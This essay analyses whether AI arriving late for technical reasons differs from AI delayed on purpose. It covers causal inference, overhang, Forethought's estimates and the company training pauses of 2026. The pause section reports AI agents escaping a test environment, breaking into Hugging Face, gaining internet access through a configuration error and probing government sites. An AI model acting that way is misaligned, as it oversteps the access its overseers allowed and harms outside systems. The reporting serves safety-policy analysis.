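# Exogenously long AI timelines versus deliberately imposed delay

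## What makes advanced AI arrive late?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that can do more or less any intellectual work a person can, and superintelligence means one that does it far better than people. "Advanced AI" covers both. The philosopher Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, does not define the two more exactly because his reasoning does not depend on the exact boundary. Researchers, companies and governments disagree about when such systems will arrive and whether a late arrival would be good.

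Advanced AI may arrive late because it is hard or expensive to build, whatever anyone wants. The literature calls this exogenously long timelines; a plainer name is technical delay. Companies or governments may instead choose to hold AI back, which is deliberate delay. Decisions made for other reasons, such as a trade restriction, may also slow progress, which is unintended delay. People who argue about pausing AI tend to use the same arguments for all three: idle computing power will accumulate, more actors will catch up, rivals will race, and researchers will have longer to make the systems safe.

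### The inputs to AI progress

AI progress needs compute, algorithms, data, people and money. Compute is the chips, data centres and electricity used to train and run AI systems; running a finished model is called inference. Training begins with pretraining, in which a model gains its basic abilities from a large dataset. This is the slowest and most expensive stage, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Developers then use reinforcement learning (RL), setting the model tasks and rewarding the results they want. Algorithmic progress means better methods that reach the same capability with less compute. Investors provide the money for chips and researchers as long as they expect a return.

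*Takeoff speeds presentation at anthropic* guesses that software (algorithms, data quality, prompting and tools) drove about half of AI progress over the preceding five years. If that is roughly right, a country that froze its stock of chips would still see AI improve, but more slowly.

AI systems now do some of the research too. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, attributes the company's acceleration in 2026 mostly to long-term investment in research and compute, and in smaller part to automation, according to Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026). He thinks AI could help find improvements in pretraining as early as 2027. The speaker in *takeoff speeds presentation at anthropic* thinks an AI that could do all of AI research might speed up software progress perhaps tenfold, though good ideas could get harder to find and experiments could need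 too much compute.

That possibility is why people worry about takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it. They call a takeoff fast or slow depending on how long it lasts. In an example from AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a year and a half passes between the first AI that fully automates coding and one that beats the top human experts at virtually every cognitive task, if nobody deliberately slows down. The group, which publishes forecasts and policy proposals on AI, says it is highly uncertain about the speed.

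### Terms for what a delay changes

Overhang has no settled definition. The word first described a situation in which hardware was plentiful but nobody knew how to turn it into AGI. Later writers use it for the extra compute that developers could put into training if they chose to. In the broad sense, which covers both uses, overhang means inputs to AI, chiefly compute, that have accumulated but have not yet been turned into capability. A rebound is faster-than-usual progress after a delay ends, as developers use up the overhang.

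Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend, and much of the case for delay is that it would give researchers more time for this work. Proliferation is the spread of an AI capability to more actors. The lead is how many months the front-runner is ahead of its closest rival. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, says US frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

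Catch-up time is how long a rival would need to reach the front-runner if the front-runner stopped. It can be longer than the lead. AI Futures Project points out that Chinese companies train their models partly on the outputs of American ones, and could steal American algorithms, so they would have less to learn from if American progress slowed.

A state hazard grows with the time spent in a risky situation, while a step hazard comes with each advance in capability, however long the advance takes. Bostrom compares humanity with a heart patient who is considering bypass surgery. Each day without the operation carries a small chance of a fatal heart attack, which is a state hazard. The operation carries a large one-time chance of death, which is a step hazard. Waiting adds to the total risk of a heart attack, and it makes the operation safer only if a better surgeon becomes available.

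### Technical delay

Advanced AI may arrive late because present methods cannot reach AGI with any amount of compute, so progress depends on a discovery that nobody can schedule. Or a method that works may exist but be too expensive for anyone to use, in which case the date depends on how quickly chips get cheaper and algorithms get more efficient. Investors may also move their money elsewhere if progress keeps getting more expensive and returns disappoint.

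The last case is hard to classify because investors choose whether to fund AI. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) lists a general decline in funding as one of the ways AI could slow down, alongside deliberately halting risky work. A sensible way to classify such a delay is by why investors left. The delay is technical if they left because AI is too hard to build for the price, and unintended if they left because of a recession unrelated to AI. Governments could also turn a technical delay into a deliberate one by agreeing not to raise the money that a very expensive AGI would need.

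### Deliberate delay

The smallest deliberate delay is one company that pauses voluntarily. National pacing rules bind every company in a country, and AI Futures Project describes four for the United States. The simplest is an order to temporarily stop improving frontier models, which the government could enforce by making companies spend all their compute on outside customers. Even then, companies could stockpile training data, and engineers would keep finding more efficient ways to run existing models. Another rule would set minimum shares of compute, for example 70 per cent for outside customers and 25 per cent for safety research that the company must publish, leaving 5 per cent for making models more capable. A government could instead let companies use only older models in AI research, such as those that finished training at least nine months earlier. Or it could set a ceiling on risk,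 such as a 1 per cent chance of existential catastrophe per company per month, and have outside assessors estimate the risk. The group prefers the ceiling if a government runs it well, but acknowledges that an incompetent or malicious government could do the most damage with it.

A cap on training runs forbids runs beyond a set size or models beyond a set ability. In November 2026, Pachocki proposed a version of the second kind, in which laboratories would agree on a common capability limit and on what they must demonstrate before anyone passes it. He suggests perplexity as one measure of capability. It measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text, and lower is better. Exame reports that on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code, the logarithm of perplexity was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. Pachocki thinks unknown new abilities may appear around 0.68 to 0.70. A limit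 based on perplexity would be hard to apply because every laboratory uses different data, and improvements made after pretraining raise a model's ability without changing its perplexity.

Other measures restrict the inputs to AI development. Grace mentions regulating the production and trade of chips. In Bostrom's summary, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose 2025 book warns that superintelligence would kill everyone, want a global ban on advanced AI, the computing infrastructure behind it and research into better algorithms. Limits on chips alone would still let researchers find methods that need less computing power, while a research ban alone would not stop chip production. Grace cites two precedents for research bans, the moratorium that early recombinant DNA researchers imposed on themselves and the US Food and Drug Administration's ban on human trials of strep A vaccines, which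 ran from the 1970s to the 2000s.

A treaty would extend any of these rules across borders. In June 2026, Anthropic raised the idea of "a global coordination mechanism" to slow or pause AI, loosely modeled on missile treaties, according to Scientific American.

### Unintended delay

Grace gives a good historical example of a delay that nobody wanted. Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of mould on bacteria in 1928, but no one seriously tried to make a drug from it until 1939, even though no authority had forbidden the work and bacterial illness was killing about 300,000 Americans a year.

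Export controls are the obvious current example in AI. The United States restricts the sale of advanced chips to China to stay ahead of it, which slows Chinese developers. From Beijing's side this is deliberate delay, but its purpose is to keep one country behind, and any effect on when the world first gets AGI is a by-product. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues for a slower frontier and also asks the United States to maintain its export controls.

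Limits on power supply can delay a training run. A data centre may stand half empty because the utility has not built the power line, or a town may refuse planning permission over noise and electricity bills. Human decisions cause these delays, as they do deliberate ones, and other decisions could end them. But nobody planned to use the extra months for anything, and in that respect they are closer to technical delays.

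### Bostrom's two timing variables

Bostrom divides the calendar differently. One variable is the time from now until AGI first becomes technically deployable. The other is any further wait that people choose between that moment and deployment at scale. The launch date is the sum of the two. In his main calculation with this split he treats the time until AGI as exogenous, which means that its value comes from outside the model: he sets it at 0, 5, 10 or 20 years and asks only how long to wait afterwards. (Often a short while, on his assumptions.)

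A delay can be exogenous and still result from human choices. Bostrom says that the time until AGI depends largely on technical difficulty and on investment choices, which fierce competition currently drives. He takes those choices as given because he is writing about company leaders or policymakers who already have a finished AGI and can no longer do much about past investment. The same delay can therefore be exogenous for one decision-maker and a choice for another. A company's board must take its rivals' spending as given, but a government that regulates all those rivals can influence it. If the major powers acted together, little besides the technical difficulty would remain outside their control.

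His split also leaves out cases where a government or company halts training years before AGI exists, as in the real pauses of 2026. When he later lets the decision-maker choose the time until AGI as well, they can shorten it but not extend it beyond the default.

### The company pauses of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents, AI systems that act on their own over many steps, had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that the company had stopped reinforcement learning (RL) training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and was still holding back its largest planned RL run. The new safeguards have a longer-lasting effect, since OpenAI estimated that its monitoring used compute equal to roughly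 20 per cent of the inference it monitored. This continuing use of compute is closer to a slowdown, which lowers the speed of progress, than to a pause, which stops it for a time.

The next pause came in September. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) attributes it to a research model that used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, while KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* attributes it to other incidents. During the pause, OpenAI set teams of agents to attack its own defences, and they found unknown software flaws that could have given them access to the live internet. The company fixed the flaws and resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after it had stopped, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.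 Teknisk Ukeblad's *OpenAI stanser trening av de nyeste KI-modellene* reports that the company expects to need more pauses as the technology develops.

Amodei announced on 30 November that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve alignment and the security of the model's weights. He said the delay was not a response to an incident. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to help build the next one, though UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) notes that Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days. Smaller-scale research continues, which Amodei admits makes up for some of the lost time.

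Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, written by a software developer, notes that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see the new one, so outsiders cannot check the delay directly. The company had already listed the delay as a risk to investors in its stock-market filing of 26 October. The article takes this as a reason to believe that the schedule did change, because a false prospectus carries legal risk. Anthropic meanwhile released new models on 9 November.

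As of early December 2026, OpenAI has resumed training, while Anthropic's delay continues and may be extended in January if the company is not satisfied with its progress on security. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) reports that OpenAI postponed its GPT-6.1 Astra model over safety criteria but released GPT-6.2 models in mid-November, and that neither company has announced a general halt. Pachocki's common limit remains a proposal. OpenAI's two training pauses each lasted two weeks or less, and Anthropic's six-week delay is also shorter than the gap of a few months that Amodei describes between leading companies.

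### A slowdown or a moratorium

Amodei writes that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable", and he wants instead to slow it enough to get through a dangerous stretch safely. Daniel Eth, quoted in thezvi's *The Pacing of the Frontier*, compares pausing to stepping on a car's brakes and pacing to not bolting a rocket engine on the back. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project thinks pacing is not enough. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), he argues that getting the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate with China.

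"Pause" is also used for two policies with different requirements. A slowdown provides time, perhaps years or decades, for alignment research or for better institutions. One leading state or company can begin it alone, each measure adds a little delay, and ordinary safety regulation may be enough. A lasting moratorium aims to prevent superintelligence permanently or indefinitely. It requires the great powers to agree and to enforce the agreement, perhaps under threat of force, and its rules must cover methods not yet invented. Critics say this becomes harder every year because general scientific progress makes AGI easier to build, so controls must tighten until either everyone lives under surveillance or science stops. Defenders answer that monitoring tools could advance faster than the forbidden technology.

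A temporary moratorium can be hard to distinguish from a permanent ban. Bostrom fears that a moratorium presented as brief might become permanent without anyone deciding that it should. Yudkowsky and Soares propose a treaty of unlimited duration, but on Bostrom's reading they still seem to want superintelligence eventually.

An argument about late AI may depend only on the date, in which case the cause of the delay doesn't matter. It may also depend on which inputs kept growing during the delay, who stopped development, and whether they can restart it. Each argument therefore has to be checked for whether it holds under a technical delay, a deliberate delay, both, or neither.

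## Why is learning that AI will be late different from making it late?

Suppose somebody proved tomorrow that nobody can build AGI before 2045. The proof would show that AGI is harder to build than many people now think, and a hard technology is probably safer in some ways because it is likely to improve slowly. If the great powers instead agreed to forbid AGI until 2045, the date would be the same, but the agreement would be no evidence about how hard AGI is. Nor would the agreement make AGI harder to build, so it would not bring the safety that comes with a hard technology.

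Discussions of timelines often move from one case to the other without noting the difference. The forum post *Are short timelines actually bad?* (2023) goes from the question of whether an early arrival is bad to a list of reasons to speed AI up, with avoiding a race with China at the top. That step is valid only for reasons that depend solely on when AI arrives.

### Seeing and doing

Conditioning means changing a belief because of an observation, while intervening means setting something by force and asking what follows. The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes an intervention as do(X = x) to distinguish it from observing that X equals x.

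Galles and Pearl (2013), in *Testing Identifiability of Causal Effects*, explain the difference with a garden sprinkler. The season affects whether it rains and whether the sprinkler is on, and both rain and sprinkler wet the pavement. Someone who sees the sprinkler running can infer that the season is dry and that it probably did not rain, but someone who switches it on can infer neither. Galles and Pearl model switching it on by replacing the equation that sets the sprinkler according to the season with "on" and leaving the rest of the model alone. The sprinkler still wets the pavement, but whether it is on no longer depends on the season.

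A confounder is something that triggers an action and also causes the outcome. When a patient vomits after taking a drug, the cause may be the drug or the illness the doctor prescribed it for. With AI, the obvious confounder is technical difficulty, which makes AI arrive late and may also make takeoff slow.

*A cubical formalisation of topos causal models* (2026) contains the most extreme example of this difference. A hidden cause, present with probability p, determines two effects that do not influence each other. Observing one effect makes the other certain, but forcing the first to happen leaves the second at probability p. Suppose the hidden cause is that AI is hard to build, which has a probability of 50 per cent, and the two effects are a late arrival and a slow takeoff. Then learning that AI will be late makes a slow takeoff certain, while making AI late leaves the chance of a slow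 takeoff at 50 per cent. The real connection is looser, because a takeoff depends on more than how hard AI is to build.

### An easy world and a hard world

In this illustration, which uses invented numbers, AI is equally likely to be easy or hard to build. Easy AI arrives in 2030 and carries a 40 per cent risk of catastrophe. Hard AI arrives in 2045 and carries a 15 per cent risk, perhaps because takeoff is slower. Before anyone knows whether AI is easy or hard to build, the risk is the average, 27.5 per cent.

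If a reliable forecaster reports that AI will arrive in 2045, the world must be the one where AI is hard to build, and the estimated risk falls to 15 per cent. The estimate falls because people have learned that they were already in the safer world, not because anyone has made it safer.

Now suppose governments forbid AGI before 2045 without knowing which world they are in. In the hard world the ban changes nothing, and the risk stays at 15 per cent. In the easy world the ban delays the same easy AGI by fifteen years, to 2045. The overall risk therefore depends on how those extra years change the risk in the easy world.

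| Effect of the fifteen years on the easy world | Risk in the easy world | Average over both worlds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 27.5% |
| Researchers and institutions make some progress | 25% | 20% |
| Progress makes up the whole difference | 15% | 15% |
| Conditions get worse | 50% | 32.5% |

The ban is as good as the forecaster's news only if the extra years cut risk in the easy world by 25 percentage points. That could happen, but someone has to explain how.

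Galles and Pearl describe the usual remedy for confounding, which is to evaluate the action separately at each level of the confounder and then average. In this illustration, that means adding half of the risk in an easy world that arrives in 2045 to half of 15 per cent. Their method assumes that every combination of observed values sometimes occurs in the data, but no easy world arrives in 2045 unless someone delays it, so observing undelayed worlds can't supply the risk in that world. There is also only one real history to observe, and nobody can yet measure how hard AGI is. Estimates of a delay's effect must therefore come from reasoning about what would change during it.

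If the risk is a step hazard that exists because nobody knows how to align systems beyond a certain level, it will still be 40 per cent after fifteen years in which nobody works on the problem. A state hazard of, for example, 0.2 per cent a year would add about 3 percentage points to the total over the same period.

Late arrival is weaker evidence of difficulty if other things can also make AI late. Suppose a long recession or a shortage of electricity delays AGI until 2045 in one easy world in five, and the lost years do nothing for safety. Someone who learns that AI will arrive in 2045 should then put the chance that the world is easy at one in six, and the risk at about 19 per cent rather than 15. The more often people delay AI for reasons unrelated to safety, the less reassuring a late date should be.

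Forecasters can keep these causes apart by stating what they assume. In August 2026 AI Futures Project gave its dates "conditional on going as fast as is technically feasible", which excludes deliberate delay. It then titled its 10 November update "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". A reader who trusts that update and later sees AGI arrive in 2045 would have to conclude either that the group badly misjudged the difficulty or that something held AI back. Only the first would be reassuring about takeoff.

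### Why difficulty and takeoff speed go together

Davidson's *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (2023) supports the link between hard AI and slow takeoff. It measures takeoff as the time between AI that could readily automate 20 per cent of the world's cognitive tasks and AI that could readily automate all of them. Davidson's middle guess was that training AGI with the methods of 2020 would take 10^36 FLOP (a FLOP is one arithmetic operation). Given that guess, he put the probability of a takeoff of under a year at about 25 per cent, and of under three years at about 50 per cent. With a middle guess of 10^31 FLOP, a hundred thousand times less, the probabilities would be about 40 and 70 per cent. He stressed that these estimates were not robust, and they are now almost four years old, but the argument does not depend on their exact values.

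The length of takeoff depends on the size of the gap between partly and fully capable AI. Davidson guessed that full automation takes 10,000 times as much effective compute (compute adjusted for better algorithms) as automating 20 per cent of cognitive tasks. If AGI is easy to build, today's systems are already close to it, so the gap must be small. If AGI is very hard to build, the gap can be large. In his model, Davidson found it difficult to produce a takeoff of more than ten years unless AGI needed at least 10^38 FLOP.

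If AGI is hard to build, progress may also be slower by the time it comes within reach. Developers can raise the share of the world's chips they use for training only until they are using most of them, and chips may be close to their physical limits by then. Davidson thinks both problems are more likely if even the 20 per cent stage is hard.

With difficulty held fixed, the association reverses, and a slower takeoff brings AGI sooner because useful but limited AI appears earlier and speeds up research. In Davidson's model, shortening takeoff by two years delays AGI by three. *conditioning on gradual take-off implies shorter timelines* reconciles the two patterns by arguing that someone who thinks each improvement is hard should expect both a gradual takeoff and a long wait, but that at any given difficulty a gradual takeoff reaches AGI sooner. Commenters objected that this depends on what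 one holds fixed. If AGI would arrive in the same year in a gradual and a sudden scenario without AI's help with research, that help makes the gradual one faster, but if AI half as difficult as AGI arrives in the same year in both, the gradual one can reach AGI later.

Two forecasters can both be right when one associates long timelines with slow takeoff and the other associates them with fast takeoff, because they are comparing different sets of possible worlds. Neither comparison shows the effect of deliberately delaying a technology whose difficulty stays the same.

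Newer modelling shows a similar association. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) runs many simulations with different assumptions about how AI speeds up its own development. In 17 per cent of all runs, each doubling of that speed-up takes less than about 0.7 times as long as the one before, when better research judgement is the only thing driving it. The share rises to 35 per cent among runs that reach a superhuman coder, an AI far more productive than a company's best programmers, in 2027. This is partly because some assumptions make automation more powerful both before and after that point, and partly because the group built in a correlation between improvement in coding and improvement in research judgement. That correlation is an assumption about a shared cause, so the simulations are not independent evidence for one.

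Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the model's creators, is unsure that the correlation is right. He suggests that long timelines might bring an extremely fast takeoff because a vast stock of compute will have accumulated. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* includes the related claim that the compute overhang is probably smaller now than it will be later. If either is right, AI's late arrival could itself speed up takeoff, working against the effect of difficulty.

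Davidson lists deliberate slowing, out of concern about the risks, as a separate cause of a slow takeoff. This matters for policy because people can slow development during takeoff, however difficult the technical problems are. The value of slowing down depends on how fast takeoff would otherwise be. Planned Obsolescence's *Not all short timelines are created equal* describes a fast view, in which AI could bring centuries of ordinary technical progress within months or less. On that view an extra year or two to adjust would be very valuable, but people who expect no takeoff see little to gain from the extra time.

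### Forethought's three dates

The most detailed comparison of early and late arrival is Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a research note by William MacAskill and Mia Taylor. It addresses people deciding where to put money and effort to make AI go better. They cannot choose when AGI arrives, so MacAskill and Taylor ask how much good they could do if it arrived at various times. Conditioning on the arrival date is the right method for that question, but the differences it finds between dates do not measure the effect of moving the date.

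The scenarios begin when AI fully automates AI research and development. If that happens by the end of 2027, one of today's leading American companies will very likely be responsible, and software improvements will probably drive rapid gains. Few industries outside software will have adopted AI widely. Countries will have no binding international agreements on AI, and the US government will not be spending heavily on AI safety. The AI safety community will be fairly rich from its investments in AI companies but will have too little time to spend most of the money.

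By 2035 the world will have had about a decade to absorb AI at or above the present level. The United States probably still leads, though perhaps through different companies or a government project, and China has a substantial chance of leading instead. Progress may have been steady but slower, or there may have been a brief AI winter, when interest and funding collapse. By 2045 the two countries are about equally likely to lead, and AI has been part of ordinary economic life for years. Takeoff is probably slowest in this scenario, and people might have a lot of human-level AI labour to help them during it.

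MacAskill and Taylor then estimated how good the future would be at each date, assuming that AI does not take over. On their scale, 0 is the value of a future in which AI takes over and 1 is the value of the best achievable future, according to a footnote in the forum copy, *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage*. They assumed that nearly all the value lies in futures close to the best one, and multiplied four probabilities, each conditional on success in the rows above it.

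| Chance of | Taylor 2027 | Taylor 2035 | Taylor 2045 | MacAskill 2027 | MacAskill 2035 | MacAskill 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding rule by fewer than 20 people | 76% | 80% | 75% | 80.1% | 86.5% | 80.1% |
| Avoiding other catastrophes, such as war or engineered pandemics | 97% | 96% | 95% | 98.5% | 97% | 95.5% |
| Enough people with good enough values holding power | 57% | 65% | 55% | 16.0% | 19.5% | 13.7% |
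| Avoiding failures of moral reflection or of bargaining between values | 50% | 55% | 40% | 34.5% | 41.6% | 40.1% |
| Published value of the future | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.043 |

Taylor and MacAskill both rate 2035 highest. Taylor values it 29 per cent above 2027, and MacAskill 54 per cent. They attribute the fall from 2035 to 2045 mainly to the greater influence of authoritarian governments such as China's. Taylor's four figures for 2045 multiply to about 0.157, not the published 0.14, which narrows the gap between 2035 and 2045 but does not change her ranking.

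MacAskill's and Taylor's estimates differ fivefold, mostly because of the row on values. MacAskill thinks that people whose values would lead to a near-best future may be rare, so he gives that row 16 per cent for 2027, while Taylor gives it 57. Most of the gain from 2027 to 2035 also comes from the rows on values and reflection, which are the hardest to check. Taylor calls her numbers in several rows illegible guesses, meaning she cannot spell out the reasoning behind them. MacAskill is particularly unsure about the reflection row.

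Forethought presents the exercise as rough. It had expected 2045 to come out best, because an early arrival seemed so chaotic, but changed its mind while working through the estimates. It says a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could easily have put 2027 first. It cares more about the conceptual point that the value of avoiding a takeover depends on how good the future would then be. The figures are best read as two people's judgements, and they don't support the claim that delaying AGI from 2027 to 2035 would improve the future by 29 or 54 per cent.

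### Forethought's reasons under a deliberate delay

The reasons behind the estimates are more useful than the estimates themselves, because readers can check whether each reason also applies to a deliberate delay. Forethought wrote the reasons for a late arrival in general, so the conclusions here about deliberate delay are inferences.

Forethought gives two reasons to expect a slower takeoff on longer timelines. One is that if each improvement in AI is difficult, expensive or slow, AGI arrives later and takeoff takes longer. These obstacles are a confounder because they cause both the late arrival and the slow takeoff. A ban does not make any improvement harder to find, so this reason does not support a deliberate delay.

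The other difference concerns feedback loops. AI can speed up its own progress by improving software, designing better chips or producing more chips, and Forethought expects it to automate the faster loops earlier. An early intelligence explosion, the burst of progress that could follow once AI does its own research, would therefore probably run on software, while a late one would depend more on building factories. But if AI is late because software alone was not enough, the software loop has already failed to produce an explosion, whereas after a government-imposed delay that loop is still available once the restrictions are lifted. If chip production has been automated in the meantime, developers could start with several loops at once.

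Forethought argues that a slow takeoff would help because institutions would get more warning and more use out of AI labour they can trust. Weaker, trusted models could also monitor stronger ones, which works badly if abilities jump. In scenarios where the United States dominates, Taylor puts the risk of a coup there at about 22 per cent on the 2027 timeline, 10 per cent on the 2035 one and 7 per cent on the 2045 one. She expects the risk to fall partly because later takeoffs would be slower. A ban that ends before takeoff starts secures none of these benefits by itself. Restrictions that hold during takeoff could secure a good part of them, since they lengthen the period in which people can react. A year of delay before AI automates its own research therefore has different benefits from a year added to that automation, even if AGI's successors arrive on the same day.

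Better strategic understanding carries over more fully to a deliberate delay. Forethought expects that if advanced AI arrives in 2035 or 2045, there will be an extra eight to eighteen years of progress in science, philosophy, mathematics and the design of institutions, perhaps sped up by AI at about today's level. A deliberate delay would also allow time for this progress, but its rules could reduce the benefit. A ban broad enough to remove current models would also remove the tools that might speed up this progress, and a ban on algorithms research might stop some alignment work.

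The effect on adoption also depends on the kind of delay. More years would give governments and businesses time to get used to AI at its current level. Forethought weakly expects this to be good overall, despite the dangers of misinformation and easier bioweapons. A pause on training more capable models would allow this, and AI Futures Project's rule that companies spend most of their compute on outside customers might speed it up. A ban on all large models would stop or reverse adoption.

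Money and people for safety work should also grow with time. The effective altruism movement, a network of people and donors who try to do the most good they can, has funded much early work on AI risk and has grown by about 10 to 25 per cent a year. Forethought thinks a similar pace is not implausible for another ten to twenty years. Over eight years, that would multiply resources by about two to six. Resources would also compound during a deliberate delay, but much of the wealth is in AI companies, whose value a strict pause could cut. An AI winter would do the same in a technical delay. Governments would have more time to notice the problem in either case, though a government that has imposed a delay has presumably noticed it already.

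Some of the bad news about late AI also doesn't apply to a deliberate delay. Forethought points out that today's methods may be unusually safe, because training on human writing gives models a deep understanding of human values. On longer timelines, a different method is more likely to produce superintelligence. If AI is late because present methods failed, this is true almost by definition. During a deliberate delay, present methods may still work well, and developers could return to them afterwards. The risk returns if the rules limit compute but let researchers look for methods that need less of it.

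The clearest drawback that both kinds of delay share is that danger accumulates with time. If the years just before superintelligence carry a raised chance of war or engineered pandemics, Forethought would want as few of them as possible, other things equal. The estimated effect is small, since the chance of avoiding such catastrophes falls by only 2 to 3 percentage points between 2027 and 2045. A delay would add less danger if it stopped AI before it could help people make weapons than if it came after those abilities had spread.

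How much China and other rivals gain depends partly on when AI arrives and partly on who holds back. Forethought also notes that the AI safety community is now close to the leading companies and will probably lose influence as the field grows and governments take control. A deliberate delay would not obviously prevent this loss. A government-run delay might speed it up, though it could also give safety specialists a formal role they lack today.

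### Which worlds manage to pause

Even if people could compare many possible histories in which AI was held back with ones in which it was not, confounding could distort the comparison. Galles and Pearl give a parallel from economics. Higher taxes may come before a recession because they caused it, or because experts saw the recession coming and raised taxes in response. Governments would not impose a pause at random either, and whatever led them to do it may also affect how things turn out. Applying this to pauses is an inference from causal theory, since no one has observed a world in which AI was held back for years.

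A joint delay requires rivals to negotiate, accept inspections and keep their promises. Countries that can do all that would probably handle advanced AI better even without a delay. Suppose that a quarter of easy worlds cooperate well and face a 16 per cent risk, while the others face 48 per cent, so the average is still 40 per cent. Only the cooperative worlds pause, and pausing cuts their risk by a quarter, to 12 per cent. They then look 36 points safer than the rest, though the pause itself lowered their risk by only 4 points.

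A scare can produce the opposite error. Suppose AI systems do something alarming early on in half of the easy worlds, and the risk is 60 per cent in those worlds and 20 per cent in the others. Only the alarmed worlds pause, which cuts their risk by a third, to 40 per cent. They are still twice as dangerous as the worlds that never paused, so pausing looks harmful even though it removed 20 points of risk.

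A real joint delay might involve both, because a scare could help persuade rivals to cooperate. The two distortions would then work in opposite directions and might not cancel. The numbers above are invented, like the earlier ones, but they show why the success of a world that paused would not establish what a pause would do for a world that had to be pushed into one.

Forethought's note touches on a related form of selection. Taylor's estimate of how well people would reflect on their values assumes that they have already avoided an AI takeover, a concentration of power and other catastrophes. Those dangers are harder to handle if takeoff is fast, so getting through them in 2027 is stronger evidence of a society's competence than getting through them in 2045. Taylor thinks estimates should account for this. The table above therefore compares societies that overcame dangers of different severity.

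In practice, no one can change the date of AGI and leave everything else alone, as Pearl's operator does. A treaty would bring inspectors, verified chip counts and habits of negotiation that might outlast it. Threats or sabotage could delay AGI just as long but leave the great powers close to war. Even if both delayed AGI until 2045, the risks when it arrived would be very different. An estimate of a deliberate delay's effects therefore has to specify how people would bring the delay about.

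The company pauses of 2026 show the same problem on a small scale. OpenAI's pauses followed incidents with its own agents, while Anthropic's delay did not. Someone comparing AI companies' incident counts would find some of the highest among those that paused, and could wrongly conclude that pausing does harm.

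## Does unused computing power pile up in both cases?

A common objection to pausing AI is that chip factories would keep running, so developers could train far larger models once the pause ended, and capability might jump. People raise the same worry about AI that is late for technical reasons. In both cases, the risk of a jump depends on which inputs kept growing and whether developers were using them.

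A useful definition of overhang for comparing delays is the gap between the capability that existing inputs could support and the capability that developers have reached. Compute overhang is easiest to express as a ratio. If the largest training run so far used 10^26 FLOP and a developer could start one of 10^28 tomorrow, the compute overhang is a factor of 100. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* uses the term for hardware that people could divert to powerful AI as soon as the software exists, so chips that are busy answering customers' questions count as well as idle ones.

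The ratio means little unless it assumes a particular level of algorithms. The forum post *Taboo “compute overhang”* reports that the writer's friends, when asked, most often took the term to mean that enough hardware for human-level AI already exists. The post argues that this meaning is useless, because with good enough methods people could train such an AI on very little hardware.

A commenter there distinguishes two gaps. Before AGI, there may be a gap between the largest training run anyone has tried and the largest anyone could afford. After AGI, there may be a gap between what the first system gets out of its compute and what better software would get out of the same chips. Developers who use every chip as it arrives will close the first gap, but the second may still be large.

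### Where the idea comes from

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the idea to a wide audience. According to *Superintelligence 6*, the notes of an online reading group on the book, Bostrom calculates an AI system's rate of progress by dividing the effort going into it by how hard it is to improve. He thinks improvement could be easy if developers find one last insight when everything else is ready, or if they can make a working system much larger just by buying more hardware. Muehlhauser and Bostrom (2014) pointed out in *Why we need friendly AI* that if hardware was already cheap and plentiful when someone found the algorithms, AIs could soon outnumber people.

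The argument is at least four years older than the book. *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (Shulman and Sandberg, 2010) examined the claim that cheap hardware would soon lead to human-level AI. In *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), a summary of their talk, Sandberg argued that if hardware is the obstacle, the first human-level AI will need about as much computing power as its makers can afford. They will have little left for extra copies, and later progress will be limited by how fast new hardware arrives. If software is the obstacle, hardware will have passed the necessary level years earlier, and the makers can immediately run many copies, or faster ones.

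Sandberg thought software was the more likely obstacle. Since 1970, hardware capacity had grown a billionfold and the number of people in computer science twentyfold, but AI had not improved as radically. He suspected that the necessary discoveries have to come one after another, so 10,000 researchers working for a year probably can't match 1,000 working for ten. He concluded that it is "hard to coherently argue for a late but smooth singularity".

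That seems to contradict Davidson's model, in which hard AI goes with a slow takeoff. Sandberg and Davidson disagree because they mean different things by "hard". Sandberg assumed that hardware would pass the level of the human brain more or less on schedule, so a long delay after that had to come from software. Davidson measures difficulty by the compute that training requires. If training AGI takes 10^38 FLOP, AGI can arrive very late while compute is still scarce, so a late but smooth takeoff is quite possible.

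### A five-year delay, case by case

If compute is the bottleneck during a five-year delay, little overhang forms before AGI. Developers have a method that works, but the training run it needs is too expensive. They use each generation of chips as it arrives, and AGI appears in a run that takes nearly all the compute one developer can afford. Better software might still get much more out of the same chips afterwards.

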